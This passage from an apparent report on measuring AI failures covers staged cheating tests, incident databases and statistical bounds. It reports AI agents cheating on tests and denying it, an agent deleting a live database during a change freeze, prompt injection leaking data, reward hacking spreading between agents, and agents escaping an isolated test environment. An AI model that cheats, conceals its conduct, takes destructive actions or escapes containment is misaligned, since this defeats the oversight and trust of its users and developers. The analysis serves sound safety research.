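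The scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. No study of papers, courts or code could have revealed that difference, and even another staged test might not have. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in material they read, but they cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. If two safety tests from one company rank the models so differently, a count of invented citations is unlikely to predict either result.

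Cheating is hard to detect even in a laboratory. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and LLM judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Asking the agent is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

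Staged tests have weaknesses of their own. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% does not measure how often it would cheat on ordinary jobs. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the field it judges.

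### What records have that tests lack

Public records reflect what people did with an AI's output, which tests of a model usually don't cover. This matters for safety because a common safeguard is to have a person approve the output. The audits of papers measure on a large scale how well such approval works in practice, and it works poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' sample of biology preprints, about 85% of the invented references were still there after peer review and publication.

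Bad references are among the easiest AI errors to check, so reviewers who miss them will probably miss subtler errors too. But nobody had told most of these reviewers to look up the references. The figure describes ordinary review, and people with clear instructions to look for AI errors might do much better.

Records also include users and situations that a test designer might not think of, such as a tenant arguing a case alone or a lawyer using a chatbot because his firm's research service is too limited. They also show how people act when mistakes have real consequences. Steven Schwartz filed six false citations in Mata even though he risked a fine and his reputation, while a volunteer in an experiment loses nothing by accepting one. And if models repeat the same insecure pattern across many projects, researchers can measure how far it has spread only by examining those projects.

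### What the records leave out

Aviation databases list close calls as well as accidents. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which counts as an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and as an accident if it burns someone first. Public records of AI errors contain mostly accidents. If an author deletes an invented reference before publishing, for example, no archive shows the close call.

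Most of the studies also count errors without measuring the harm they cause. An invented reference in a paper's introduction counts as much as one that supports a drug dose. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a rare attempt to rate severity. It publishes 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and labelled by an LLM.

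| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

These shares don't apply to agents in general, because nobody verified the reports and people have more reason to post about an agent that deleted a database than about one that renamed a file. The breakdown is still useful because a total alone wouldn't show that about four in five of the reports describe no damage or a loss that the user could recover.

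The other problem is delay. Patent applications usually take 18 months to appear, Zhao and colleagues' monthly estimates end in August 2025, and the code studies include nothing after April 2026. By contrast, Gray Swan's newest results are dated November 2026. By the time a study of records comes out, many users have moved to newer models. Its findings about how well people check may stay relevant for longer, because the way reviewers and judges work changes more slowly than the models do.

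### Collections of reported incidents

Another approach is to collect reports of harm directly. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems of every kind, from chatbots to robotaxis. It numbers each event and groups all reports about it under that number. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, drawn from journalism, academic work and official investigations. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached 1828.

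McGregor designed the database to help people learn what can go wrong when someone deploys a system, and it can do that without being complete. It can't show how often things go wrong. Between May and July 2026 the database added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election there had prompted him to work backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as frequencies.

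The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021, almost five years earlier. It also has 19 entries for errors in court filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records. Charlotin lists 435 court decisions from the second quarter of 2026 alone. Even if all 19 entries were court cases from those months, the general database would have included only about 4% as many cases as Charlotin.

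*The Agent Incident Registry* covers only events that involve AI agents or similar systems. Its 487 records describe events from 2022 to 2026, and each includes a source and a supporting quotation. It separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions. The registry counts this as harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because no customer was known to have been harmed.

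| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but this share mostly reflects who publishes rather than how dangerous agents are. If the number of vulnerability reports and research demonstrations doubled with no additional cases of harm, the share would fall to about a quarter, even though no agent had become safer.

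One security researcher's website supplied more of the registry's records than any other source. Vendors that disclose their problems are more visible than those that don't, and safeguards that work seldom make the news. For instance, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A developer that disclosed nothing would look better in any ranking based on such reports. The registry's creators reject its use for risk scores because of this uneven reporting and because it lacks denominators.

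Even a comparison inside the registry can mislead. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may be dangerous, but the difference could also come from the kinds of records in each group. Nearly all the records about assistants are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, while more than half of those about autonomous systems are attacks and failures in actual use.

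The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Its creators compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. An attacker plants an instruction in every one of those tests, so none of them covers a failure like Replit's, where nobody was attacking. (The creators disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.)

### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

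Researchers sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 150 includes 60 marked fish, or 40%. The first catch was therefore about 40% of the lake's fish, and the lake holds about 500. In general,

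estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both lists

If two incident databases contained 200 and 150 events, with 60 in common, the estimate would again be 500. Together the databases would list 290 different events, so about 210 would be missing from both.

This works only if an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists that draw on the same news break that condition. Suppose 1,000 incidents really happened and newspapers covered 300 of them. One database includes 200 of the 300 and the other includes 150. If their selections are independent, they will share about 100 events, and the formula will give 200 × 150 ÷ 100, or 300, which is only the number of incidents in the news. The overlap contains no information about the other 700, because they had no chance of entering either list. The result would be lower still if both databases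 favoured the most sensational stories, because they would share more events.

The existing databases share news articles as a source. The OECD builds its monitor of about 18,935 incidents and hazards from them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined entries from that monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third collection, and could represent each of the 9,705 entries with one media article. *The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, but does not use them to estimate a total. Its sources overlap and are not random samples, so the duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

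The estimate can also be too high. A list of English-language reports and a list of Japanese ones would share few events, and the small overlap would make the formula greatly overestimate the total. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If researchers failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared events because the two databases described them differently, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750.

For court filings, matching Charlotin's list with those of Lexis and Westlaw would at best estimate the number of written decisions about AI errors, since all three lists depend on a judge having written one. A random audit of filings would make a much better second list because it would not depend on whether a judge had noticed anything. If the audit found 40 filings with invented cases and only two of them had led to an entry in Charlotin's database, his list would capture about 5% of such filings.

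### When nobody has seen a severe failure

The most serious failures may be too rare to appear in any sample. Seeing none still provides some information. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when *n* is large,

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 runs of an agent without a severe failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

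Even when the assumptions hold, a low failure rate can mean many severe failures. If people run an agent a million times a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 severe failures daily.

The formula's assumptions rarely hold in practice. One is that someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d), which is ten times as high when *d* is 10%. For rule-breaking that an agent conceals, *d* might be close to zero, and then a clean record puts almost no limit on the failure rate.

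The cases must also be independent, and runs of the same model often aren't. A hundred employees who get the same confusing instruction will make different mistakes, but a hundred copies of one model may all make the same one. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks run 100 times each, and any fault affects every run of a task, the researcher has only 100 independent cases.

| Assumptions about 10,000 runs with no known severe failure | 95% upper bound |
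|---|---|
| Independent runs, people notice every failure | 0.03% |
| Independent runs, people notice one failure in ten | 0.3% |
| 100 tasks run 100 times each, a fault affects every run of a task, people notice every fault | 3% |
| The same 100 tasks, but people notice only one affected task in ten | 30% |

The last two rows are extreme cases, because models' answers vary somewhat from run to run. If a fault appeared in only half the runs of an affected task, the 3% would fall to 1.5%, which is still 50 times the simple bound.

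Agents can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject cheats did not fully stop the spread, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing a rejected cheat. Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Counting them as 1,200 independent cases would therefore be a serious mistake.

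The right *n* also includes only cases where the failure could have happened. If 500 of the 10,000 runs gave the agent permission to delete files, the bound for destructive deletions is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, before any correction for missed or shared faults. A new model version may behave differently, so a developer can't assume the old count applies to it.

Staged tests can help by creating many more situations in which a severe failure is possible. But repeated runs of one scenario, like copies of one model, tend to produce similar results, so a hundred new scenarios would usually tighten the bound on the failure rate far more than a hundred repeats of an old one.
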